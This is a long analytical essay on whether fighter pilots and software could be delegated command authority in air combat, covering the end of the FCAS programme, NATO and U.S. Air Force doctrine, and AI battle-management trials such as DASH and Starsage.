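The idea had some official support before the joint programme collapsed. In June 2023, the air force chiefs of France, Germany and Spain signed a shared vision of collaborative air combat at the Paris Air Show. The text was not public, but General Jean-Luc Moritz, who directed FCAS for the French air force, described it to reporters. According to Defense News (2023), he said the new aircraft would be a "command fighter" that could control uncrewed aircraft, command other combat aircraft, perform C2 functions and fight on its own. AI and data links would let the pilot manage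 the battle from the air.

Moritz's definition covers less than the MDTF, since the pilot directs crewed and uncrewed aircraft but no ships or cyber units. He also stressed that "command" and "fighter" mattered equally, because the aircraft would have to survive. The two roles could easily conflict. A pilot who is dodging a missile cannot also decide whether a drone 100 kilometres away should attack a launcher, and the battle is likely to need the most managing at such moments.

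Péna, who was chief of staff of France's air defence and air operations command when he wrote, set out a more cautious version. He would keep the design of the air campaign centralised so that its parts fit together, but let people at the tactical level make some decisions that shape the operation. He describes the chain of command changing from a pyramid into something like a spider's web, with a broad base of connected units.

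He attached two conditions. The first is training, because tactical leaders today are far removed from the thinking at headquarters and rarely understand the wider air campaign in detail. They would have to become "strategic lieutenant colonels" who understand that a choice made in a cockpit could alter the whole operation. This is a significant concession from a supporter of delegation, because software upgrades would not give leaders that understanding.

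The second condition is technological. The pilot must receive only useful information, at the right moment, because cockpit decisions leave so little time. Péna also wanted these leaders to have close exchanges with the headquarters staff throughout the operation, so that they always knew what the commander intended. His plan works well for saving time but less well for surviving the loss of headquarters, since a pilot who has lost contact can no longer have those exchanges.

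### What is left when the links fail

The proposal's main weakness is that an enemy who creates the need for delegation by cutting communications may also cut off the data and services that make delegation safe.

Verney and Vinçotte have a partial answer, because links rarely all fail together. Jamming might cut a base off from headquarters but leave short-range links between aircraft working, or block one satellite and not another. An opportunistic network would preserve whatever connections remained. Péna saw promise in laser links, which can carry about 2 gigabits a second and are extremely difficult to jam, although cloud can block them.

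With only a local network, the formation's fighters and drones could still find the launcher, work out its position, follow it and hit it with their own weapons. But the pilot could not ask for a satellite image or a second opinion on the vehicle's identity. The pilot also would not know if special forces had moved into the area since the last update, if the frigate had already fired at the launcher, if a government had tightened its caveats or if the two sides had agreed a ceasefire an hour earlier.

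Old information may be more dangerous than missing information, because it can look current. An outdated display that shows no friendly troops on a road could falsely reassure a pilot. Likewise, if the software ranks options using a list of protected sites from that morning, its ranking will not reflect any later changes. A service that runs on a distant computer would stop working without a connection, so the aircraft would need its own copy, which might be older or less capable.

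It therefore makes sense to give the pilot less authority as the links get worse. With every link working, a pilot could reasonably direct drones, ask for satellites and perhaps call on a ship, but headquarters could make those decisions too, and only the time saved would justify moving them to the cockpit. With only a local network, the pilot should probably be limited to clear targets and the formation's own weapons. In the scenario, the state of communications helps determine which functions go to the cockpit, but Verney and Vinçotte do not say which ones the pilot should lose when the pilot's own picture of the situation deteriorates. If losing a link activates the authority, an enemy with a jammer can also choose when the pilot has to decide alone. American planners have made more detailed studies of formations that lose contact.

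The air chiefs knew the network was a problem. Moritz called the combat cloud "the main challenge" of the programme and said it must resist jamming, be hard to detect and have no single point of failure. Stating these requirements did not show that anyone could meet them, and they conflict, since an aircraft that transmits a lot of data is easier to find. Airbus reports a demonstration in which drones received new tasks in flight from a crewed aircraft and software identified targets automatically. This supports the claim that a crew can direct drones from the cockpit, but Airbus does not list working through jamming among the exercise's capabilities.

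### What remains of the programme

Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron have agreed to scrap the joint fighter that was meant to use the MDTF, German officials said on 8 June 2026 (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, Reuters). Airbus and Dassault, which had developed the MDTF together, had quarrelled over control and specifications, and the two countries wanted different aircraft. Merz said that Germany did not need a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier.

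The combat cloud has fared better, at least in official statements. A German government official said it would continue as a "European system of systems", according to Shephard Media's *FCAS future fighter jet collapse*. On 17 July Macron said cooperation would continue on everything except the common aircraft and its engines. France and Germany also agreed to work on a common standard that would let all their combat aircraft, from drones to fighters, operate together, according to an AFP report on Boursorama, *Berlin et Paris resserrent les rangs après l'échec du Scaf* (2026).

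Much of this may not survive. A source told Reuters that the governments were looking for a face-saving way for the remaining parts to keep the FCAS name, and Reuters called the compromise mainly symbolic. *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* (Sprenger, 2026) reported that the existing contracts would end that year. The French trade publication Aerospatium wrote in *Un axe franco-allemand en plein délitement* that Berlin seemed to be changing course on the cloud as well.

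By October, France was treating the successor to the Rafale as a national project. General Jérôme Bellanger, the head of its air force, told a parliamentary committee that the aircraft should fly conventional missions by 2040, according to Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026). An upgraded Rafale, due in 2035, would carry some of the new aircraft's engine, sensor and missile technology first. Bellanger said that France must "absolutely continue" working with Germany and others on the cloud, and that he and his German counterpart both wanted common operational requirements for it. His statement is good evidence that the air forces still want a shared network, but it does not establish a funded programme.

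Germany has not yet chosen a fighter. In November, Defence Minister Boris Pistorius said he expected a decision by the end of March 2027, according to AviationPros' *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026). Germany could join the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme, or Airbus could develop an aircraft with other European partners for the early 2040s.

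If the two countries buy different aircraft, the MDTF will have to work across cockpits designed by different companies. A French mission commander could direct a German drone only if the aircraft could exchange data and both governments accepted the same rules about what the pilot may decide. The July agreement covers data exchange, but the rules would need a separate agreement, which may well be harder to reach than a technical standard.

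## How much delegation does current air doctrine allow?

If France and Germany write rules on what a pilot may decide, they can start from the air doctrine that NATO revised in February 2026. Doctrine tells commanders and staffs how to use their forces. NATO calls it authoritative but expects them to use judgement in applying it, so it is less binding than an order or a law.

NATO prefers centralised control and decentralised execution. A commander retains the authority to direct actions towards the objectives, but gives subordinate commanders enough authority to carry out their tasks and to make decisions when the situation changes quickly. In the earlier example, headquarters decides that eight fighters will attack a bridge, and the mission commander decides how they do it.

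The main argument for central control is that aircraft are scarce. Troops under fire may want the same four fighters that planners need for a target affecting the whole campaign, and somebody who can see both requests has to choose. But air operations also depend on quick decisions, so NATO delegates execution. It considers delegation the best option for complex campaigns, especially where communications are poor.

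That claim is more convincing for a few hours than for several days. A pilot who already has a task can finish it without headquarters, but authority to carry out one day's tasking order does not include authority to write the next. If headquarters stayed out of contact for longer, squadrons could have aircraft ready to fly but no new tasks. NATO's main remedy for losing a headquarters is to replace it with another, and it advises senior commanders to choose alternative sites in advance, plan for the loss and exchange copies of databases frequently.

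NATO also states that a crew on board "currently remains essential" for most core air missions, especially when command and control may be limited, when an aircraft may have to manoeuvre hard, or when many aircraft must coordinate closely. Uncrewed aircraft, by contrast, typically need an almost continuous link. This is a good reason to keep pilots in fighters, but a weaker reason to let them direct other people's forces, because a pilot who can complete a mission without help may still know too little to run someone else's.

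### What each post may do

The air component commander can delegate tactical battle management functions, the air-defence tasks described earlier, to subordinate units. The table compares NATO's annex on control posts and its rule on redirecting flights with the equivalent roles in the U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025).

| Post | NATO | U.S. Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| Control centre on the ground | One or more battle management functions, possibly including the readiness and use of missile units | All or part of identification, commit, engagement and airspace control authority |
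| AWACS crew | Battle management and support for all kinds of air mission; redirecting flights, if the commander delegates this | The same four authorities; redirecting forces, with a command team on board |
| Fighter crew qualified as airborne forward air controllers | Directing other aircraft's attacks near friendly troops; calling for artillery fire | Directing attacks near friendly troops; coordinating them with other weapons |
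| Fighter pilot leading a large mission | No entry in the annex | Deciding how to carry out the mission; redirecting flights, if the commander delegates this |

The two organisations word the rule on redirecting flights differently. NATO limits this authority to the mission commanders of "C2 platforms" such as AWACS. An ordinary fighter probably does not qualify as a C2 platform, though a future command fighter might.

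The U.S. Air Force allows "ground or airborne" mission commanders to receive authority to redirect missions, which seems to include a fighter pilot leading a large mission. That pilot could then divert part of the formation from, for example, a bridge to a missile launcher. The pilot could redirect only missions that the delegating commander had made available, and would have to make sure that everyone affected knew. The Air Force also states that a mission commander has delegated decision authority, "NOT control or command authority". The pilot may therefore be able to choose how to use the aircraft provided, but cannot take aircraft assigned to someone else.

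Fighters are also missing from the Air Force's list of posts that may receive identification, commit and engagement authority. The list includes only AWACS and two kinds of ground control centre. The Air Force adds that where identification is difficult, a ground control centre may be the lowest post that can order an attack on enemy aircraft or missiles. Authority would then stay with people who can compare more sources, even if the pilot is closest to the unknown aircraft.

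A more general American rule allows a weapon system whose main job is not command and control to assist or replace a dedicated control post, provided that it has "appropriate certification and delegated authority". A commander could use this rule to give a suitably trained fighter crew part of an AWACS crew's work. This would be a substantial change because the crew would have to qualify in a second profession and practise it while keeping up its flying skills.

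### National vetoes

An air component commander in a coalition cannot delegate more authority than the participating governments have granted. When a country transfers forces to NATO command, NATO recommends that a national representative come with them. This person, known as the red card holder, can veto a mission or task that conflicts with the country's caveats.

A national representative's power to object to a target works best when there is time to consult. A planner can show the German representative a proposed target a day before the attack, but a French mission commander who wants to send a German drone after a launcher may have only two minutes to consult. If the link to headquarters has failed, the representative cannot object.

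Governments could deal with this by deciding beforehand what their drones may do. Germany might allow its drones to search anywhere in the area and jam enemy radars, but require a German officer's approval for attacks on military vehicles. The French pilot could then order searches and jamming without calling anyone, but during a loss of communications could order an attack only if a German officer in the formation approved it. A commander who delegates authority over a mixed force therefore needs to know how each national veto will work when nobody can reach its holder.

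Governments can also record reservations about the doctrine itself. France, for example, will not adopt NATO's provision that the Supreme Allied Commander Europe directly tasks nuclear-capable aircraft in nuclear operations. That provision also limits delegation, because it keeps the tasking above even the air component commander.

### Distributed control in the U.S. Air Force

The U.S. Air Force has added distributed control to its doctrine, between centralised command and decentralised execution. One air component commander remains responsible for all air forces in the theatre, but can give subordinate commanders the authority to plan, prepare, execute and assess their own operations.

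Distributed control gives a commander much more authority than a pilot has when choosing how to attack a bridge. The commander could decide that the bridge no longer matters, choose a railway yard instead, write the next day's tasking order and judge whether the attack had worked. The Air Force expects to delegate such authority to an intermediate headquarters or a wing, a large unit with its own commander and staff, but does not describe delegating it to a pilot in flight.

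Its historical example comes from the 1991 Gulf War. The main air headquarters told the 7440th Composite Wing to open a second front in northern Iraq and gave it three broad tasks: attack air bases so that Iraqi aircraft had no refuge there, tie down ground forces near the Turkish border, and strike nuclear, biological and chemical facilities. The wing had its own aircraft for bombing, jamming, reconnaissance, refuelling and rescue. It wrote its own tasking order and flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day, while mission commanders put together the individual strike packages. The main headquarters kept authority over the wing's plans and occasionally gave it a specific task.

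The example shows that a wing can run a sizeable campaign of its own. It is weaker evidence for how a wing would operate without communications, since the main headquarters could still reach this one. The wing also had its own operating area, which presumably made it easier to avoid interfering with other units. Several wings sharing the same airspace and tankers would find it harder to operate independently.

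For now, American and NATO practice differ less than their doctrinal formulas do. The U.S. Air Force uses distributed control only under certain conditions and still prefers centralised control through the theatre's air operations centre. It hopes to make distributed control the norm but concedes that its lower headquarters lack the support and resources to run separate operations. Smaller operations centres are in development.

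NATO already allows the air component commander to appoint a deputy for a particular area and delegate to that deputy "some, none, or all" of the commander's authorities. The deputy can direct forces and plan and execute a tasking order. This is very close to distributed control, although NATO still lists centralised control as its preferred method.

### Orders for when contact is lost

A commander can distribute control through a mission-type order, which states the purpose of an operation and leaves the method to the subordinate. The U.S. Air Force wants commanders to add what subordinates must and must not do, and then expect them to use the rest of their authority. For example, a commander might order a wing to keep enemy missile launchers from firing on a port for three days, protect the tanker route throughout, and not attack across a certain river. The wing's commander would decide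 where to patrol and when to attack.

An order can also contain conditions-based authorities, such as one that takes effect when contact is lost. The Air Force says these are often time-limited and that commanders should state them clearly. It gives no worked example for lost contact, so the following one is invented.

Suppose the air component commander normally approves every attack on a mobile launcher. The order to a wing at a dispersed base contains this exception:

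- **Start:** the wing has tried satellite, radio and landline, and has not reached headquarters by any of them for 30 minutes.
- **Authority:** the wing's commander may send up to eight of the wing's own fighters against launchers in one marked area.
- **Limits:** pilots must identify the launcher with two different sensors and may not attack within two kilometres of a protected site. The list of sites must be less than 12 hours old.
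- **End:** the authority lapses when any link to headquarters returns, or after 12 hours. Fighters already in the air must hold their attack until headquarters confirms it.

The wing loses contact at 14:00, so the commander's authority starts at 14:30. At 15:10 the commander sends four fighters after a launcher. A radio link returns at 15:25, before the fighters reach the launcher, and the commander's authority ends. The commander reports the mission to headquarters, which has just learned that special forces are near the launcher. Headquarters recalls the fighters.

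The condition that ends the delegated authority is as important as the one that starts it. If the order had not covered aircraft already in the air, their pilots might have attacked after that authority had ended. Even with the rule, they may still do so in good faith if the wing cannot reach them, so the order should also set a time after which they must turn back.

The thirty-minute wait is a compromise. A shorter wait would help the wing catch launchers before they moved, but a brief radio fault could then trigger the wing's delegated authority while headquarters was sending other aircraft after the same target. Headquarters needs to count the same thirty minutes so that it knows when the wing may have begun to act alone.

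The Air Force acknowledges that it has no mechanisms to prevent subordinates from misunderstanding their delegated authority. It recommends, among other things, that subordinates confirm receipt of orders and explain them back to the commander. It also wants forces to practise using delegated authority before communications fail.

Conditions-based authority is in some tension with commander's intent. The Air Force complains that commanders in recent wars treated delegation as a series of "if this, then you can do that" bargains, and a conditions-based authority looks a lot like one of them. The two are compatible if the condition determines only when the authority applies, while the commander's intent guides how the subordinate uses it. A commander who tried to write an order covering every launcher and every road would return to the practice the Air Force wants to end.

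### Should NATO distribute control too?

In *Evolving C2 for Decisive Air Power*, Brigadier General Mehmet Serkan Dan (2025) argues that long-range missiles and drones have made large headquarters too vulnerable, so NATO should spread their staff and some of their authorities across several places. Dan is a Turkish fighter pilot who has commanded his country's AWACS group, and he was in charge of plans at NATO's Allied Air Command when he wrote the paper.

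Dan would keep command under one air commander. Deployment plans, contingency plans, sustainment and long-term planning would also stay at the centre. The functions he might delegate are:

- writing the near-term air tasking order
- approving dynamic targets
- controlling airspace in particular sectors
- deciding on local air and missile defence engagements
- possibly directing tactical reconnaissance and combining its results

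One regional centre, for instance, could approve dynamic targets in its area, while another took over its sector's air and missile defence if the main operations centre came under attack. Both would need the same picture of the battle and clear procedures for taking over a function and handing it back. This partly fills the gap that Verney and Vinçotte left when they proposed moving control during a mission.

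To decide whether to delegate a function, Dan asks whether doing so would increase tempo, resilience and lethality without making the operation incoherent or risking fratricide, the killing of friendly forces. Taken literally, this test would rule out all delegation, because any post that can order an attack may order one on the wrong target. A more practical test would be whether the risk is greater than under central control.

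The result of delegating a function also depends on who receives it. A regional centre that approves dynamic targets could save time and keep working after the main headquarters is hit, and its staff could still check for friendly troops. A fighter pilot might be faster but has less information and nobody to help with the checks. A pilot also could not reasonably write a tasking order for hundreds of flights from a cockpit. Dan's list is therefore a good argument for delegating to other headquarters, but most of it does little to support delegating to fighters.

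Dan's terminology can obscure this. He writes that NATO already delegates distributed control at the tactical level to air battle managers, or to fighter pilots acting as mission commanders. The U.S. Air Force would call the pilot's role decentralised execution. The disagreement is mostly about words, because Dan then says that his own proposal goes further by formally moving authorities from the main operations centre to other headquarters.

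Dan acknowledges that dispersed posts are harder to synchronise and that subordinates may depart from the central plan with unintended consequences. NATO would also have to verify that each post had the people, equipment and experience to take over. Dan credits Ukraine's survival in the air partly to its habit of moving aircraft and missile units between sites, but notes that Ukraine often flies smaller formations than NATO would. A large formation drawn from many bases would need communications that work at least some of the time, because a shared understanding of the commander's intent would not be enough to coordinate everyone.

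NATO issued its revised doctrine five months after Dan's article and kept centralised control as the preferred method. NATO has not adopted Dan's proposal, but this does not necessarily mean that NATO rejected it, since member nations had to agree the text, which takes time. *Centralised Command, Distributed Control, Disconnected Training?* (Vanderostyne, 2026) nevertheless calls the three-part formula "emerging doctrine". Vanderostyne is a Belgian officer at the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a military think tank in Germany that also published Dan's article. "Emerging" fairly describes where opinion is heading, but a NATO commander could not yet cite the formula as the alliance's preferred method.

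Vanderostyne describes Steadfast Duel 2025 as the first operational-level NATO exercise to use distributed concepts on a large scale. But he also reports that simulated scenarios in the Steadfast series are sometimes made less realistic to suit their audience. He says participants in recent exercises would have made significantly different tactical decisions if they had faced jamming and overloaded data links. Those are the conditions in which distributed control is supposed to be most useful, so the exercise is only weak evidence that it works. He wants operators to train with the same battle management software they would use in war, and with realistic interference.

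### Can a pilot direct other domains?

In one narrow case, a fighter crew can already help direct weapons in both the air and land domains. An airborne forward air controller is a specially qualified crew member who directs other aircraft's attacks near friendly troops. According to NATO, these controllers can also call for artillery fire, mark targets and keep aircraft out of one another's way.

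The arrangement works partly because it is limited. The controller holds a specific certificate, supports troops in one area and follows procedures that the artillery also knows. The proposed Multi-Domain Tactical Functions would extend to satellites, ships and cyber units. NATO's annex on control posts contains nothing comparable for a fighter.

Other parts of the doctrine assign many of these decisions to levels well above the pilot. The mobile launcher in the earlier example could be a time-sensitive target, one dangerous or valuable enough to need an immediate response. The joint commander approves such targets in advance. Specialised cells then set priorities, coordinate the forces involved and direct the attack at joint level, because most of these attacks need more than one component. An AWACS crew might redirect fighters towards the launcher, but a fighter pilot would not ordinarily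 take over the whole operation.

NATO owns no satellites and uses services provided by member states and companies. Nations keep command and control of their strategic systems and decide which requests come first. A commander can therefore pass on a pilot's request for an image but cannot delegate to the pilot the authority to move another country's satellite.

Cyber operations also stay at headquarters. A dedicated team carries them out alongside electronic warfare and other non-kinetic operations (those that do not rely on physical destruction). NATO wants clear leadership of these operations to limit unintended knock-on effects.

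Existing command relationships might still allow a modest version of the idea. The U.S. Air Force describes "direct support", in which one force is assigned to support another and may answer its requests directly. A joint commander might place a frigate in direct support of an air operation for two hours. The mission commander could then ask the ship to fire at the launcher without going through naval headquarters. The captain would still command the ship and could weigh the request against the need to save missiles for the carrier.

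This would be quicker than a request through two headquarters and would avoid giving a pilot control over a ship. However, a senior commander would have to arrange it beforehand, so a pilot could not assemble just any combination of forces in mid-flight. The Air Force wants subordinate forces to be able to plan across all domains when they lose contact with the theatre commander, but it links this to distributed control, which it expects to extend down to wings.

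### Can software hold authority?

Software cannot hold control as NATO and U.S. Air Force doctrine define it. NATO defines control as the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of other organisations. The U.S. Air Force lets commanders delegate control only to other commanders, and command itself comes from rank or assignment, which software does not have.

Some of the American wording is looser. The Air Force says that the nodes of a command and control system may be "people, places, or physical objects" that execute decentralised operations. It also allows a weapon system with certification and delegated authority to stand in for a control post. These passages probably don't mean that an uncrewed aircraft can hold authority, because the examples are crewed posts and "AWACS" is common shorthand for the crew. But someone reading them together could conclude that it can,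 so as drones take on more of the work, the Air Force should state that only people can receive delegated authority.

Even a clear statement of who holds engagement authority would not limit how much of the work that person may pass to software. An officer with that authority may contribute very little to the decision, like the pilot in the earlier example whose software has already sorted the tracks.

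The Air Force tells commanders and operators to use "appropriate levels of human judgment", especially in decisions about force. It wants them to train with machines until they have a suitable degree of trust and scepticism. This guidance, like NATO's policy on AI weapons, is too general for a pilot to work out from it whether to check every track, only the hostile ones, or none if the software has been reliable so far.

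The form of the order affects how much software could do. A programmer could fairly easily code a conditions-based authority, which has a start, an end and fixed limits. NATO already expects planners to prepare procedures for uncrewed aircraft that lose their control link. A drone that flies home after two minutes without a signal is following an instruction and has gained no authority. If it were instructed to attack any launcher it found, it would still have no authority in doctrine, but its software would be making a decision that a commander normally reserves for a person. A mission-type order is harder to automate because the recipient has to work out what the commander would want in a situation the order does not cover.

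Drones that fly with crewed aircraft will bring this problem into ordinary operations. JAPCC's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026) is a roadmap for introducing them into NATO air forces, but is not NATO policy. It describes aircraft that respond to human instructions during a mission but can carry out tactical tasks without continuous operator control. Each works with a "custodial operator", who may sit in a crewed aircraft or in a command post in the air or on the ground.

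The word "custodial" suggests that the operator looks after the drone, but it does not specify which of the drone's actions need the operator's approval. It also does not settle whether a pilot or a command post makes the better custodian, a choice that affects workload and coordination. JAPCC leaves detailed tactics and procedures to later documents and lists doctrine as still to be written.

One of its scenarios illustrates what that doctrine will have to cover. A parts shortage has grounded NATO's AWACS fleet while Russia is stepping up incursions on the alliance's eastern flank. Collaborative drones take off from dispersed sites, fill the gaps in radar coverage and pass the air picture to Allied Air Command and to crewed fighters on alert. The drones replace the AWACS radar but not its controllers, so commanders would need to decide in advance whether a ground control centre or the fighter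 crews should take over the controllers' work.

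## What has AI done in battle-management trials so far?

American trials since 2024 have tested, mostly in simulation, whether software can do part of the work of the controllers aboard an AWACS. They have also tested whether people in the air can direct aircraft that software flies. The software has produced options for battle managers very quickly, and a fighter pilot has directed one combat drone in flight. It is much less clear that either improves decisions in battle.

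### From a radar track to an order

A battle-management decision has several parts, and "AI" can refer to very different kinds of software. Some programs follow rules that an officer can read. Others use optimisation, searching for the choice that scores best on a formula. Learned models get their behaviour from examples, so it is hard to predict how one will classify a vehicle unlike any in its training examples. The table lists methods engineers commonly use, though a real system may combine them differently.

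| Part of the decision | Usual method | What the human sees |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Signal processing with set thresholds; learned models for images | Tracks on a display |
| Identify | Rules such as an identification matrix; learned models for radar and infrared images | A label, sometimes with a confidence level |
| Rank threats | A scoring formula using speed, heading, distance and the value of what the track could hit | An ordered list |
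| Match weapons to targets | Optimisation, within rules on range, fuel and permission to fire | Ranked pairs of weapons and targets |
| Propose courses of action | Optimisation and simulation; sometimes language models | Several plans with routes, timings and supporting aircraft |
| Issue orders | Message templates; learned models for speech | A draft to approve, or a message already sent |
| Monitor | Rules that compare progress with the plan | An alert when something departs from it |

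Matching weapons to targets is a classic optimisation problem. Let V<sub>j</sub> be the value of target j, and p<sub>ij</sub> the probability that weapon i destroys it. Let x<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if weapon i goes to target j, and 0 if it does not. Each weapon can go to only one target. If hits and misses are independent, the program looks for the assignment that minimises the enemy value expected to survive:

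Σ<sub>j</sub> V<sub>j</sub> × Π<sub>i</sub> (1 − p<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>ij</sub>)

Suppose a bomber is worth 10 points and an escort fighter 4. Missile A has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the bomber and an 80 per cent chance of destroying the escort. Heat-seeking missile B has an 80 per cent chance against the bomber but only 30 per cent against the escort. Sending B at the bomber and A at the escort leaves an expected 2.8 points surviving (10 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.2). Many people would instead send the better missile at the more valuable target, which leaves 3.8 (10 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.7). With ten missiles and ten targets, there are ten billion ways to assign every missile, so a computer can help a great deal.

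The answer depends on the numbers, however. If cloud cut missile B's chance of success to 10 per cent against either target, the program's recommendation would leave 9.8 points, whereas the ordinary choice would leave 4.6. Without weather data, the program would still rank its own choice first. A commander also ought to set the targets' values, here 10 for the bomber and 4 for the escort, because that is a judgment about the purpose of the mission.

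### The DASH experiments

The U.S. Air Force has tested AI battle-management tools in Las Vegas, in experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each of the three held in 2025, software teams wrote tools for one part of the decision. Air battle managers, the officers who direct fighters from an AWACS or a control centre, then used the tools in a simulated battle. Simulation is the weakest of four grades of evidence. The other three, from weakest to strongest, are live flights against scripted targets, live flights against an opponent who can choose tactics freely, and combat.

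Most of the results come from the Air Force's own accounts. DASH 1 brought together four companies, a military coding team, and American and Canadian battle managers, according to Henley (2025) in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes DASH 2, which involved six companies and a military team. DASH 3 had the same number of teams and added British operators to the Americans and Canadians. Its figures come from *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, published by DVIDS, the American military's media service.

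| Experiment | Task for the software | Speed | Options | Errors or validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List the actions that are possible, permitted and desirable, from attack to rescue | Average decision time fell seven-fold | Three times as many valid solutions | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Find the best available weapon for an identified target | Under 10 seconds | 30 times as many as people alone | Accuracy on par with people's |
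| DASH 3, later in 2025 | Build a full plan that allows for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of aircraft | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for people | Several plans for one problem | 97% viable for the best tools, against 48% for people |

These results are impressive for software that small teams wrote in a week or two, and the comparison with unaided crews makes them more informative than an ordinary demonstration. But in DASH 1, the battle managers first fought a scenario with their existing tools and then used the new software in similar scenarios, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The Air Force could have separated the two effects by having half the crews use the software first.

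The DASH 3 comparison is also uneven, because it sets the best tools against typical human performance. An average tool might score considerably lower than 97 per cent, and an excellent crew might score higher than 48. The human figure is surprisingly low for trained officers, perhaps because the time limit was tight or the standard for a viable plan was strict. Such a low score raises doubt about relying on the same officers to catch the software's mistakes, although spotting a flaw in a plan is often easier than writing a good one.

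### Why faster options are not yet better decisions

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs DASH, gave a more cautious account of DASH 2 in TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the software's options were viable. He gave the example of pairing an infrared weapon with a target without allowing for cloud. He expected people would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

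His figures do not fit well with the other published ones. Eight seconds against 16 minutes is a 120-fold gain, but a statement in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) puts the gain in speed at only 16-fold. Ten options against three is also far short of 30 times as many. The officials may have been describing different teams or different measures. Until the Air Force publishes its data, the numbers support the claim that the software was much faster, but not any particular multiple.

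A large number of options isn't necessarily useful either. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review the options for one problem. The tools avoided this by ranking their recommendations according to the situation and the commander's intent, as Collins notes. The officer can then review only the top few, but the tool has in effect already ruled out the rest.

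A fast tool can also multiply mistakes. In DASH 2, 70 per cent of one team's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force said that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. If an officer receives 20 recommendations, six of them invalid, and catches five of those, one bad attack still goes ahead. If the software lets the same officer handle five times as many targets with equal care, five bad attacks go ahead. More good attacks would happen too, and a commander might accept that trade when missiles are falling on a base, but it is much harder to justify if the targets are trucks near a village.

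The obvious remedy is to add the missing information, and Claude expected developers to do so. DASH 3 did not fully test whether they had, because weather was still not fully part of the simulation and people inserted its effects by hand, for instance by closing an airfield. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, which is a particular risk with language models. That is good news, but a tool that avoids a language model's fault of inventing an airfield can still have an optimiser's fault of failing to allow for cloud.

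The published results also measure the speed, number and validity of options, but not what happened in the battle afterwards. A viable plan can still be a poor decision if, for example, it uses the last tanker to reach a minor target. After DASH 2, Ohlund said he wanted the software to show commanders the risks of each option, along with the opportunities and equipment they stood to gain or lose. That would be an improvement, because battle managers mostly have to choose between plans that would all work.

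### Combining the tools

In May 2026 the Air Force joined the three functions in a two-week experiment called MASH. The first tool recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and the third added the support that the best matches would need. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes these outputs but does not name the algorithms that produced them. Each simulation combined tools from different companies, and the tools exchanged data through software from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

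Using several tools in sequence is closer to a whole battle-management decision, but errors can accumulate. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and nothing corrects their mistakes, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time. A later tool might catch an earlier error, such as the choice of a weapon without enough range, but it is unlikely to detect that the first tool misidentified a fuel truck as a missile launcher.

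One captain said that with the tool his team could complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. His experience is encouraging but anecdotal, and he had also had a week of practice. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that analysis was still under way and that early trends were similar to those of the previous experiments. Henley reports that the number and quality of the plans rose sharply in the second week, as developers acted on the operators' comments. But a tool that improves on one set of scenarios may not do as well in a war unlike them.

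MASH included space, cyber, sea and ground effects, so it resembled the proposed Multi-Domain Tactical Functions more than the earlier experiments did. But Ohlund said an air battle manager "doesn't have the authority to execute a space or cyber effect". He wanted the software to prepare options for whichever commander had that authority. MASH is therefore evidence for using AI to advise across domains, but not for giving a fighter pilot the authority to act across them.

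The Air Force has since held another DASH, reported in September 2026. In it, a Space Force member led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. The framework should let successful tools move to classified networks for operational use, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*.

People used the software at desks in all of these experiments, so none of them tested whether a pilot could check the same options in a cockpit.

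### An AI controller on the radio

In August 2025, pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s worked with Starsage, a system from the American company Raft that is meant to act as an air battle manager, during a joint exercise. The main claims about it come from Raft's chief executive, Shubhi Mishra, who has an obvious commercial interest in promoting it. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon conducts first test of AI air battle manager with U.S. pilots*, she told Fox News that the test was groundbreaking and that nobody had seen America's enemies try anything similar.

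The report gives two examples of what Starsage did, both more modest than the "direction" that its opening line describes pilots taking from the AI. In one, pilots reported their progress, and Starsage compared their reports with its sensor feed and the air tasking order before confirming that the required aircraft were airborne. In the other, pilots asked about threats and received a "picture call", a short description of where enemy aircraft are and how they are grouped. Starsage identified a group of five.

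Confirming who has taken off (monitoring) and giving a picture call (information) are both real controllers' jobs, and a mistake in either could be dangerous. But in neither example does the software direct a pilot in the full sense, such as by ordering the pilot to intercept one group and leave another. Because the trial was a live flight, it provides stronger evidence than DASH about whether pilots can use such a system at all, but the examples cover only the simpler parts of a controller's work.

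Mishra argued that software could cut response times from minutes to seconds by giving each pilot a personal assistant, whereas a human controller must serve several pilots at once. This would shorten the wait, but serving several pilots also lets a controller coordinate them. If four pilots each ask a separate assistant which bomber to attack, all four may get the same answer unless the assistants share a plan. A human controller would notice the clash at once. Mishra also said that people should always be in the loop for life-or-death decisions.

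### Directing aircraft that software flies

In other trials, a person in one aircraft has directed other aircraft that fly themselves. In 2024 Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa put a human battle manager in an L-39, a small jet trainer. The battle manager used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29 jets, which then worked together to defeat two mock enemy jets (Wylie 2024, *Airborne Battle Management Demonstrated with AI-Controlled Aircraft*). The flights were real, but the sensors and weapons were simulated.

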